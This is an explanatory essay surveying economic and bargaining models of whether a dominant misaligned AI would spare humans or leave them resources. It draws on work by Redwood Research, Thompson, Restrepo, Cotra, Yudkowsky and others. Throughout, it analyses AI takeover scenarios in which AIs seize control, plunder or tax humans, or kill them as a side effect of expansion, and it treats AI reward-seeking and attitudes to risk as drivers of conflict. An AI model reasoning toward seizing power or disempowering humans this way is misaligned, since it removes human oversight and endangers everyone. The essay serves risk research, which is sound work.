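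Dhoot and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that developers can shape an AI's attitude to risk. But their models answered questions about imaginary gambles and had no chance to seize anything. Forethought acknowledges that its own proposal has the same gap, since nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world. Even after perfect training, a dominant AI would compare its odds of winning with its odds of being paid.

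### An AI that can have enough

Satiable preferences could help humans even if the AI was certain to win. Suppose an AI values each extra bit of resources equally until it has half of everything, and gains nothing from any more. If that half is worth 1, fighting is worth 0.999 to an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning. A share x below half is worth 2x, so the AI accepts any x of at least 0.4995. Humans could therefore hold up to 50.05%, even if war cost the AI nothing. If the AI was certain to win, they could still hold half.

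The table gives the largest human share for several kinds of preferences when a = 0. It assumes that the AI is sure the settlement will last.

| What the AI values | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra bit of resources equally | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| The square root of its share | 19% | 0.2% | 0% |
| The tenth root of its share | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Wealth in dollars, with α = 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0% |
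| Resources up to half of everything | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |

When the AI is certain to win (p = 1), only the last kind of AI leaves humans anything, and it is indifferent between settling for half and taking everything. At p = 0.999, it strictly prefers a guaranteed half to a war it might lose.

That result depends heavily on the AI's half being secure. Suppose the AI thinks it will keep its half under the settlement with probability r, and would otherwise lose everything. Peace is then worth r to it and war is worth p, or p − a if war has a cost a. With p = 0.999 and a = 0, it will fight if it thinks the chance of losing its half is more than one in a thousand. The danger could come from humans or from accidents that a larger reserve would help it survive. An AI with no other use for the rest of the world's resources could therefore still seize them to protect its own half.

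Carlsmith discusses an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI must make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can check again and again that the paperclip exists, and make spares in case it is wrong. Its goal needs hardly any resources, but it can always use more to reduce its remaining doubt. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would lose by taking over. An AI that also cared about something it would have to neglect during a takeover might easily accept a little doubt about its paperclip instead.

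Forethought considers a related worry about risk-averse AIs. An AI that spent its wages on making paperclips could not predict how this would affect the world's long-run supply of them, and controlling the world would remove much of that uncertainty. Forethought calculates that a slightly higher wage would outweigh this motive. But a higher wage helps only while the AI is more likely to receive it than to win control, which would probably not be true of a dominant AI.

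*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a similar danger in AIs that current training methods might plausibly produce. Redwood uses "fitness-seeking" for AIs that want things such as high scores in training. Developers could find these easy to provide, but Redwood expects that capable enough AIs would probably still disempower humans to guarantee getting them.

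### Satisfying cheap preferences

Even so, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should usually give AIs what they want if doing so takes little and the developers have not caught the AIs undermining human control. Refusing would needlessly turn a potential partner into an opponent. Good people will often steal if they cannot eat otherwise. Similarly, an AI that wants high scores might cheat or seize control to get them, but developers could simply give it those scores.

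Redwood also gives a condition under which this should prevent a takeover. Suppose the AI has only desires that developers can satisfy cheaply, and developers promise it 99% of the satisfaction it could get from fulfilling them. The AI should then stay peaceful as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below 0.99 times the probability it assigns to developers keeping their promise. If it thought that probability was 95%, it would stay peaceful with any chance of success below about 94%.

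Even if it trusted the developers completely, an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning a conflict would cooperate only if they gave it more than 99.9% of the satisfaction it could get. The developers would also have to be about that reliable. If they provided 99.95%, the AI would have to be about 99.95% sure that they would continue.

Desires that take more resources to satisfy make this harder. Suppose 90% of what an AI cares about is a reward that takes few resources to provide, and 10% is its share of all resources, which it values in proportion. If developers reliably provide the reward, peace with a share x is worth 0.9 + 0.1x to the AI. A takeover attempt, which could lose it both, is worth p, its probability of success. With p = 0.9, the AI would accept peace with no resources, since the reward alone is worth as much as fighting. With p = 0.999, it would demand 99% of all resources and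 leave humans 1%. The reward makes the largest share humans could keep without a fight ten times larger in this case, but that share still falls to zero as p approaches 1.

Redwood is more concerned that satisfying such an AI's easily satisfied desires would let it concentrate on its ambitions. Developers would therefore need to know that the AI had few other unintended desires, which is harder than finding the easily satisfied ones. When Redwood offered the language model Claude Opus 4.6 charity donations and other small rewards to learn what it wanted, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood was unsure how much to believe these denials.

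Redwood says that AIs whose desires take little to satisfy would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity, and it does not present its proposal as a defense against a dominant AI. It mainly hopes to get better safety research from earlier AIs, which want to do well on their tasks and can't yet plausibly overpower their developers.

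## What the AI would lose without human work

A conflict that killed or scattered humans would also end their work. If an AI wanted that work, losing it would be part of the AI's cost of conflict, a, even if humans could not defend themselves. Suppose an AI were certain to win, but everything it controlled afterward would produce 10% less without human workers. Humans could then hold a tenth of everything without giving the AI a reason to attack.

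### Trade, taxation and plunder

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, works out when an AI that cares nothing for human welfare would still leave humans something. In the model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson first assumes that humans can punish theft, then weakens their position three times.

At the start, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Let E be its payoff from trade, S its payoff from a theft that goes unpunished, and −P its payoff if humans take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. Thompson assumes that S > E > −P. If humans are better off punishing a theft than tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and trades. Humans then receive the market price, which is their best outcome in the model. If they are worse off punishing it, the AI steals and they get nothing for their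 zinc.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong for humans to punish, but lets humans flee to equally strong rivals. An AI that steals everything drives people away and earns less from then on, so it may prefer to take only as much of their zinc as it can without making them leave. A dominant AI has no such rivals, so humans would not have this protection against it.

In the next version, a single AI rules humans who cannot leave. It still has a reason not to take everything, because people who expect to lose all they make will make less. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler gains from his subjects' prosperity because he can tax it. The AI can plunder humans, which brings in S the first year and only s in each later year, or tax them, which brings in T every year. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, where E is the return from trade.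 Trade brings in the least because the AI has to pay for what it gets.

Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the value it places today on one unit of income next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient AI has a higher δ. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Plunder is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI will tax if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

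Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra income from plundering this year. The left side is the yearly income that plunder destroys, discounted because the loss begins next year. (The condition for skimming has the same form, with T as the AI's income from skimming and s as its income after people flee.)

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition is 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and plundering is worth 11. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and plundering is worth 19. An AI with δ below 2/3 would be very impatient, discounting next year's income by more than a third. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

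Taxed humans get nothing in return and keep just enough zinc to make producing more worthwhile. Thompson acknowledges that slavery fits the same logic. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as they raised output by more than they cost.

The last version gives the AI only one chance to take from humans, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. Humans therefore make only what they need for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Let I be the AI's payoff from leaving them alone, and let β be its discount factor over the wait for delivery. Thompson now assumes that S > E > I > s. Paying in advance is worth βE, so the AI does so if

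β ≥ I/E.

If trade is worth 6 to the AI and leaving humans alone is worth 3, the AI trades as long as β, which measures its patience, is at least 1/2. Humans then receive the full market price. If the AI is less patient, it leaves them alone, and they live on what little they make for themselves.

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse with each change, but this doesn't match the payoffs. Humans who are paid in advance do as well as humans who can punish theft, and better than humans who pay taxes. This result depends on a changed assumption. Under taxation, taking the little that a plundered population makes is worth more to the AI than trade (s > E). In the last version, with payment in advance, trade is worth more (E > s). If the earlier ranking still held, the AI would take what little humans made instead of paying them to make more.

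The last version also assumes that humans can refuse to work. An AI that could hurt them at will might force them to produce zinc, much as slave owners have forced people to work. A strike would also require billions of people to hold out together, and the AI could break it by offering a few of them good terms.

### What the tax implies for the human share

Thompson's model can be put in terms of the human share. Suppose the payoffs are tons of zinc and plunder takes a whole year's output, so that S = 10 is everything. A tax of 4 then leaves humans 60%. The lowest tax the AI would accept instead of plundering is (1 − δ)S + δs, so the largest human share is

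δ(1 − s/S).

This is also the AI's cost of conflict, a, because the AI is certain to win. With δ = 0.9 and s = 1, it comes to 81%. An AI that humans could not resist could therefore still have a very high cost of conflict. But the AI would set the tax, and it would have no reason to leave humans 81%. It would keep raising the tax until the lost production outweighed the extra revenue.

The protection depends mostly on s, the AI's yearly income after it has taken everything. Thompson sets s low because discouraged humans produce little, but machines that could do the same work would raise it. The table shows the effect of raising s, with S = 10 throughout.

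| AI's yearly income after plunder (s) | Largest human share if δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which the AI accepts a tax of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 45% | None |
| 9 | 9% | None |
| 10 | 0% | None |

Once machines bring in more than the tax did, the AI will not settle for the tax, however patient it is. Patience could make things worse for humans, because a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing them. Suppose it taxes humans for ten years while it builds robots, then takes everything, and earns 5 a year from the robots' work after that. Before subtracting the cost of the robots, this plan is worth about 45 at δ = 0.9, compared with 40 for taxing forever, and about 495 at δ = 0.99, compared with 400.

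Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. If the AI were dominant, they would have to offer something it could not simply take.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson gives a standard economic reason to think human output would still be valuable. Even if an AI were better than humans at producing zinc, it might have better uses for its time, such as designing spacecraft. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century.

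For example, suppose a robot can make 10 circuit boards or 10 deliveries in an hour, and a person can make 1 board or 5 deliveries. The robot is better at both, but it gives up one board for each delivery it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a board. If the person and the robot's owner agree to trade half a board for each delivery, both gain. The person can spend an hour making deliveries and get 2.5 boards instead of making 1, and the robot's owner gets 5 deliveries for 2.5 boards instead of giving up 5.

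The argument holds only if robot time is scarce, since an owner with idle robots would give up nothing by using them for deliveries. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) argues more generally that computing power will stay scarce enough to force machines to specialize, which would leave people the work that requires judgment or physical presence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage and gives a similar example with hot dogs and buns. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he objects that the example assumes everyone's labor will continue to exist. People need food, and the land that grows it has other uses. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Europeans could have profited by trading with Native Americans and leaving them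 their land, but the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

In the delivery example, an hour of the person's work saves the robot's owner at most 5 boards. Suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour could instead run another robot, which would make 10 boards. An owner who could take the land without penalty would gain at least 5 boards an hour by replacing the person, even after giving up the deliveries and even though the person's comparative advantage is unchanged. To be worth keeping, the person would have to live on less than half of what a robot needs.

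Human work protects humans from a selfish dominant AI only if that work is worth more to the AI than the resources humans live on. Comparative advantage does not guarantee this, because it determines only who should do which job.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's case for trade assumes both sides can refuse it. He compared two countries trading with each other to the same two countries without trade. Each could refuse a bad deal, so trade could only help, but horses could not refuse. If the ruler of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted each country to make what it made most efficiently, but the Portuguese might have gained nothing. This is the more basic objection, since humans who turned down a dominant AI's terms would have almost nothing to fall back on.

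The history of horses is a little less grim than Yudkowsky's reference to glue factories suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account of how engines, especially tractors, reduced the need for draft horses, and how owners sold many of them for slaughter. But a commenter on the post puts the American horse population at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million when the comment was written. Another reader says horses survived because people enjoy riding them. If so, the recovery owes little to the value of horses' labor.

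*AGI & War* explains why strong countries today seldom benefit from conquering weak ones. The United States gains more by trading with Mexico than it could by occupying it, because most of Mexico's wealth comes from the skills and effort of its people, which are hard to seize. If AIs could do the same work, most wealth would lie in land, minerals and machines. A conqueror could take these and run copies of its own AIs in place of the population. With cheap replacements for human labor, the AI would lose less by fighting and could seize wealth more easily.

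### How little human work might be worth

Economists disagree about how far AI would push down the value of human work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes an economy in which computers can do every job, given enough computing power. Nobody would pay a person more than the cost of doing the same work by computer, so human work is worth at most the computing power it saves.

Restrepo also explains why humans would not keep any essential work to themselves. If they did, that work would stay about the same size while the output of everything else grew with the supply of computers, and it would hold back the whole economy. Computers would eventually have to do that work too. Humans might keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance.

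In the simplest version, total output is proportional to

Q + H,

where Q is all the computing power in the economy and H is the computing power needed to replace all human work. If human work disappeared, output would fall by the fraction H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and a long-run limit of 10^54 for all computers. At that limit, eight billion people would account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total. An AI that lost all human work would barely notice.

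Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about wages, and shows that in this economy workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI and work as they used to. But Restrepo notes that this reasoning fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the rest of the economy for these resources. The reasoning also holds only if an AI would let the zone exist.

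Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks limited land will eventually push wages down. Adding workers to a fixed supply of land makes each one less productive. If output grows with the square root of the number of workers, for instance, a hundredfold increase in workers cuts the wage to a tenth. Better technology can offset this for a while, but Barnett expects progress to slow as it nears physical limits. In a world of human workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because people would starve and labor would become scarce again. With AI workers, wages could stay below that level, because AIs could keep working for any wage that covered their energy costs. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

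People could still live on capital and transfers, as in Barnett's picture of a peaceful future. But they would no longer have useful work to protect them, just when they most depended on the AI to respect their property.

Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to readers of an earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, who had objected that AI could replace workers as engines replaced horses. Tabarrok argues that the two cases differ in three ways. Engines could do everything horses did, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology to become more productive. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the gains on things other people make.

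The third difference protects people only if a dominant AI doesn't take what they own, which is the point in dispute. The second helps only if a person with good tools is still worth more than a robot with the same tools. That leaves the first, and the best evidence for it comes from physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect that moving and handling objects is much harder for computers than mathematics. If essential physical tasks take enough computing power, humans could keep doing them for a long time, and would do them forever if computing power stopped growing or the tasks proved impossible to automate.

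### How far AI depends on people now

AI in 2026 could not survive without people. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out that people run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone would probably kill itself too. A small AI running on solar panels and scavenged chips might last longer than the grid, but it would lose most of today's computing power.

Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR has tried to define when this dependence would end. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build and repair the robots that did all this. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years and possible within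 five.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about how soon AI will stop needing humans. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. He thinks robots lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies, and that chip factories rely on know-how that nobody has written down. If every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and expects AIs to learn the missing know-how through training or trial and error.

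The robots of 2026 are still too few to replace many people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, about 70% of them to places such as labs, schools and exhibitions. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives a lower total, about 19,100, but puts more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial use. Both totals are far below the tens of millions of people that Cotra guesses today's AIs depend on.

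The robots now at work have narrow jobs. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that BMW admits the humanoids it is testing are slower than its workers. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a robot that cut one step in making seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, but the head of another robot maker told Xinhua that humanoids still cannot run a whole production process without people. Robots do worse in unfamiliar places, though they are improving there too. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 homes new to them, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behavior.

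For now, this dependence gives even a dominant AI a strong reason to keep some people alive and working. But even tens of millions of workers would be only around 1% of humanity, and the AI would not have to leave them free. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. Cotra and Lee discuss how an AI might direct these workers through cameras and earpieces, so they would need little expertise.

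In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a later stage when removing humans from an industry would raise its output, because their work would no longer be worth the food they need. Once AI production as a whole reached that stage, losing human work in a conflict would not reduce the AI's output.

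## Whether a very small share would keep humans alive, and why an AI might grant it

Humans might be able to live on a share of resources that sounds like nothing. Let m be the subsistence share, the smallest share of the disputed resources on which humans could go on living. Bargaining power secures their survival only if m is no larger than the most the AI would concede rather than fight:

m ≤ 1 − p + a.

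The dominant AI in the earlier examples would concede up to 0.11% of everything. That would be enough if humans could live on 0.01%, but not if they needed 1%.

Even a minute m does not guarantee that humans survive, because the AI might lose even less than m by fighting. Optimists commonly argue that m must be minute because space is so large. But suppose the AI is certain to win (p = 1), humans need one billionth of everything, and the AI would lose one ten-billionth in a conflict. The AI would concede at most a tenth of what humans needed to live, and they would die.

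A larger universe would not have helped them, because it shrinks m and a equally. Let M be the value to the AI of what humans need, C the AI's cost of conflict in the same units, and R the value of everything at stake. The test then becomes

M ≤ C + (1 − p)R,

and R drops out when p = 1. A larger R helps only if the AI might lose, and only if defeat on Earth would also cost it the resources of space. In that case, if m is one billionth, a one-in-a-billion chance of defeat would protect humans even if conflict cost the AI nothing else. An AI with p = 0.999 would concede about a million times what they needed.

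The need for a minimum share also changes how humans bargain. The basic model assumes that humans would survive surrender, so a dominant AI can demand everything. If any share below m would kill them, they have nothing to lose by fighting, and an AI that wants to avoid a war has to leave them m. But if m is larger than 1 − p + a, humans fail the test and the AI would rather fight.

### What sparing humans would take

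Estimates of m range from about a third to about a trillionth, depending on what humans would keep and what the AI would otherwise do with it.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, considers an AI that surrounds the sun with collectors but leaves a hole so that Earth still gets daylight. The AI would lose only the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sun's output, although growing their food would take much more.

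Earth moves, so the hole would have to move with it. Collectors could move aside whenever they came between Earth and the sun, but each would then need sensors and thrusters. A simpler design would leave a permanent ring-shaped gap around the sun in the plane of Earth's orbit. Seen from the sun, Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide. A ring of that width covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sky, nearly 100,000 times as much as Earth does.

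Even this ring is too narrow, because its width was calculated as if the sun were a point. If the collectors were as far from the sun as Mercury, a ring that let light from the whole solar disk reach Earth would cover about 0.7% of the swarm. That is more than the dominant AI would concede. But the AI could recover most of the light by putting more collectors beyond Earth's orbit. Since m is the smallest share on which humans could live, it depends on the workable design that gives up the least light, and is probably much closer to Yudkowsky's figure.

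An AI would face other costs long before it had enclosed the sun. If exponentially multiplying machines took Mercury apart to build the swarm, the work might take about thirty years. Earth's daylight would hardly dim until the last two or three.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) argues that the main drawback of sparing humans is delay. The quickest way to expand into space might be to turn Earth into one large factory, which would kill people as a side effect, for instance through waste heat. Industrial heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, nearly a hundred times what humanity's energy use produces today, would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees Celsius. Doubling that heat ten more times would take the surface past the boiling point of water.

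To spare people, the AI would have to limit what it builds on Earth and build elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks this would probably slow its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would lose less if it boiled the oceans and kept people in a shelter, and less still, perhaps about a trillionth, if it scanned their brains and ran them as computer simulations, called uploads. Many people would regard uploading as death, and Redwood counts it as death if the person would object on reflection.

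*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that supports figures of this size. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. In a month, the AI would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion. It could lose more if alien civilizations were spreading toward Earth and claiming territory first, but Matolcsi puts that loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year.

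Human needs look enormous compared with what Earth has today. Housing eight billion people at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometer, would take about 6 million square kilometers. That is roughly 4% of the world's land, or more than 5% of the habitable part. Farms now cover about 34% of all land, and it would take many years before much less could feed everyone. To keep their present standard of living, people would also need nearly all the raw materials they now produce.

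| What humans keep | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Today's farmland | All land on Earth | About 34% |
| Housing at Bangladesh's density | All land on Earth | About 4% |
| Daylight, through a permanent ring | The sun's output | 0.004% to 0.7% |
| Daylight, through a moving hole | The sun's output | 0.000000045% |
| A year in which the AI holds back | The reachable universe | One part in 5 billion |
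| A month in which the AI holds back | The reachable universe | One part in 60 billion |
| Life as uploads | Long-run resources | About one part in a trillion |

### How a large share becomes a small one

The first and last rows can both be right, because an AI that gives up 5% of its resources at the start does not end up with 5% less. Suppose its industry doubles every T years until it has filled all the space it can reach. Giving up a fraction f of its starting resources then delays everything by

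T × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

If T is one year, giving up 5% delays the AI by 27 days, giving up 34% delays it by about seven months, and giving up half delays it by a year. On Ord's figure, the AI loses about one part in 70 billion of the reachable universe during a 27-day delay. Giving up a twentieth of what it has at the start therefore barely reduces what it has in the end.

Which figure to use in the test depends on how patient the AI is. For a perfectly patient AI, the long-run figure is right and m is tiny. If the AI values each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay reduces the prize's value to it by about 0.08%, and humans barely pass the test against an AI that would concede 0.11%. If it values each year 10% less, the same delay reduces the value by about 0.9%, and humans fail the test.

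Redwood Research lists impatience among the things that could get humans killed, but adds that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. Fighting takes time too, so impatience can raise a as well as m. Suppose the AI is certain to win and loses only time, whether it fights humans or spares them. Humans then pass the test if fighting would delay the AI longer than sparing them would, no matter how patient it is or how many galaxies it could gain. If sparing them takes a month, they are protected if a takeover would take a year, but not if it would take a day.

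Humans also have to pass the test in the early years before a later share can help them. A billionth of the reachable universe would support far more than eight billion people, but most of it is millions of light-years away. In the first year, humans need land, food and breathable air on Earth, just when the AI has the fewest other places to build.

### Why a low price is not enough

Humans who fail the test will live only if the AI has some other reason to spare them, and the small size of the share they need does not give it one. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he could make only about two billion such payments, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. He will pay for a particular one only if he wants to. Likewise, an AI that cares nothing for humans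 would not leave a hole in its swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, because it would do slightly better without one.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, predicts that AIs will keep humans alive on a meager share. One commenter finds the comparison to billionaires compelling but points out that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Billionaires do sometimes make such gifts, but the people who benefit don't choose what they receive.

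Let k be the share of all resources that the AI would give up to keep humans alive, for whatever reason. After it has won, it will spare them if

k ≥ m.

Neither p nor a appears here, so humans could survive even if they were completely helpless. If m is a billionth, k only needs to be a billionth.

Bargaining theory does not guarantee this protection, because k depends entirely on the AI's values and its beliefs about the world. An AI that cares about human survival for its own sake is already slightly aligned, and bargaining was supposed to make even that unnecessary. Humans would also have no way to enforce the arrangement, so the AI could end it if it changed its mind.

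A tiny k would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. Suppose that killing most people would raise the AI's chance of winning by one in a million. That extra chance is worth a millionth of everything to the AI, so an AI with a k of one billionth would kill them. Redwood Research likewise expects very small motives to protect people from industrial expansion, but not from an AI that finds killing useful for seizing power or actively wants them dead.

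### Slight concern for humans

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could easily have a k large enough to matter. His main evidence is that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can neither help nor harm them. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this. Humans became kind without anyone designing them to be, so the lack of a reliable way to align AI doesn't show that an AI would have no kindness at all. If an AI's values are a messy mix of many separate preferences, as human values are, there are many chances for at least one of them to favor the creatures that already exist. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers train them in settings where kindness to humans is rewarded.

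Christiano takes seriously the counterargument that developers keep training AIs as they become more capable, whereas evolution shaped human values while human ancestors were not very clever. If kindness were a disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear, but he doubts that it would usually be a disadvantage.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's essay, replied that an AI could care about humans in many ways, few of which would turn out well. It might grant every person's wishes within some budget of energy, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. Soares also doubts that a tiny budget for humans would go to humans. An AI might prefer to spend it on turning them into something it liked better, just as people who could satisfy the desires of fish for $5 might prefer to spend the money on turning the fish into something wiser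 and friendlier.

Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. If someone wanted to help a creature and learned that it considered the proposed help as bad as death, they would normally try something else. They could find out that the creature doesn't want to die without having a complete theory of what it wants. The exchange moved Soares somewhat, and he came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them in some direction it preferred.

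Soares and Yudkowsky restate the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its training data, including a preference that free people get what they want. They expect its other preferences to distort that one. Humans who want to preserve nature would still remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes too. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

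These examples show that k > 0 is too loose a condition. The AI has to care about living humans in particular, in a way they would recognize as sparing them, and have no stronger conflicting preference. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reader worries that an AI in a hurry might turn the whole biosphere into computing hardware. The post's author replies that a sufficiently stingy AI could let that happen and restart humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives. Everyone alive at the takeover would then be dead, even though humanity would have a future.

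That post is otherwise hopeful about how well the survivors would live. Its author compares humans to a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which people would probably want to preserve if doing so were safe and took a trivial amount of resources. Farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, but a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so no such reason to treat them badly. It could also organize whatever resources it gave them as well as physics allowed, so a meager share might support a very good life. The limit on that share would be permanent, and it would stop humans from ever becoming a rival to the AI.

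Another commenter there calls this balance very fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more. The balance is less fragile than that if m is as small as a billionth, since k could be anything from a billionth to a hundredth without giving humans much power. But nobody has measured k for any AI, and a number that small would be very hard to distinguish from zero in behavioral tests.

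Redwood Research worries that an AI might sincerely value human survival enough to spend a billionth of its resources on it, yet never act on that. It argues that people and organizations almost never do a good job on priorities that are extremely small and unlike anything else they are doing, even when acting on them would take little effort. Redwood considers this outcome plausible but unlikely, because an AI managing the industrial expansion of a whole planet would be better placed to handle such details.

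### Payment from others

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them to gain something from others. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive, or trust it more. Redwood Research also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same. Only a tiny fraction of the universe's powerful beings would need to care about human survival, as long as they were willing to devote enough resources to it, and Redwood thinks it very likely that some such beings exist. It is less sure that they would use their resources this way, or that the AI would take such trades into account.

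The payment would have to be worth at least m to the AI and be for living humans. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Those aliens would not need anyone to stay alive in the meantime, and they might not be kind.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes puts the chance that aliens give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive at 5% to 10%. The aliens would need an unusually specific kind of kindness, one that left them sad about losing these particular humans even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere.

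### The chance of being in a simulation

In Matolcsi's proposal, the reward comes from humans in worlds where they stayed in control. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through space, it then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI inside one could not tell it from reality. Eventually, a misaligned AI takes over one of the simulated worlds. If it leaves the people there in peace and alters itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it harms people instead, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

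A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it assigns to that. If its world is real, sparing humans costs it one planet. If its world is a simulation, sparing them earns it ten. It should therefore spare them if

10q > 1 − q,

which holds if q is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi acknowledges that the real cost might be a year's delay instead of one planet. In that case the simulators would have to pay more, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would agree to set aside one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources.

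One commenter doubts that this gets around ordinary bargaining theory. An AI that won could run its own simulations, in which young AIs did well by ignoring humans, and it could run more of them than humans could if it was more likely to win. Humans can give an AI something in return only in worlds they control, so their chance of gaining control limits how much they can offer.

This limit is easy to work out for an AI that cares about its total resources across all these worlds. Let s be the probability that humans end up in control, and f the fraction of their resources that they pay. The AI expects to gain sf and to give up (1 − s)m, so it accepts if

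m ≤ sf/(1 − s).

With s at 10% and f at one ten-millionth, humans could obtain a share of about one part in 90 million. That is more than fifty times the share lost to a year's delay, on Ord's figure. Matolcsi accepts the limit but replies that it doesn't matter because humans need so little.

It also helps that s can be larger than 1 − p, the humans' chance of winning a conflict, because s includes worlds where humans solved alignment and never faced a hostile AI. It could be 10% even if humans in the other worlds had no chance of winning.

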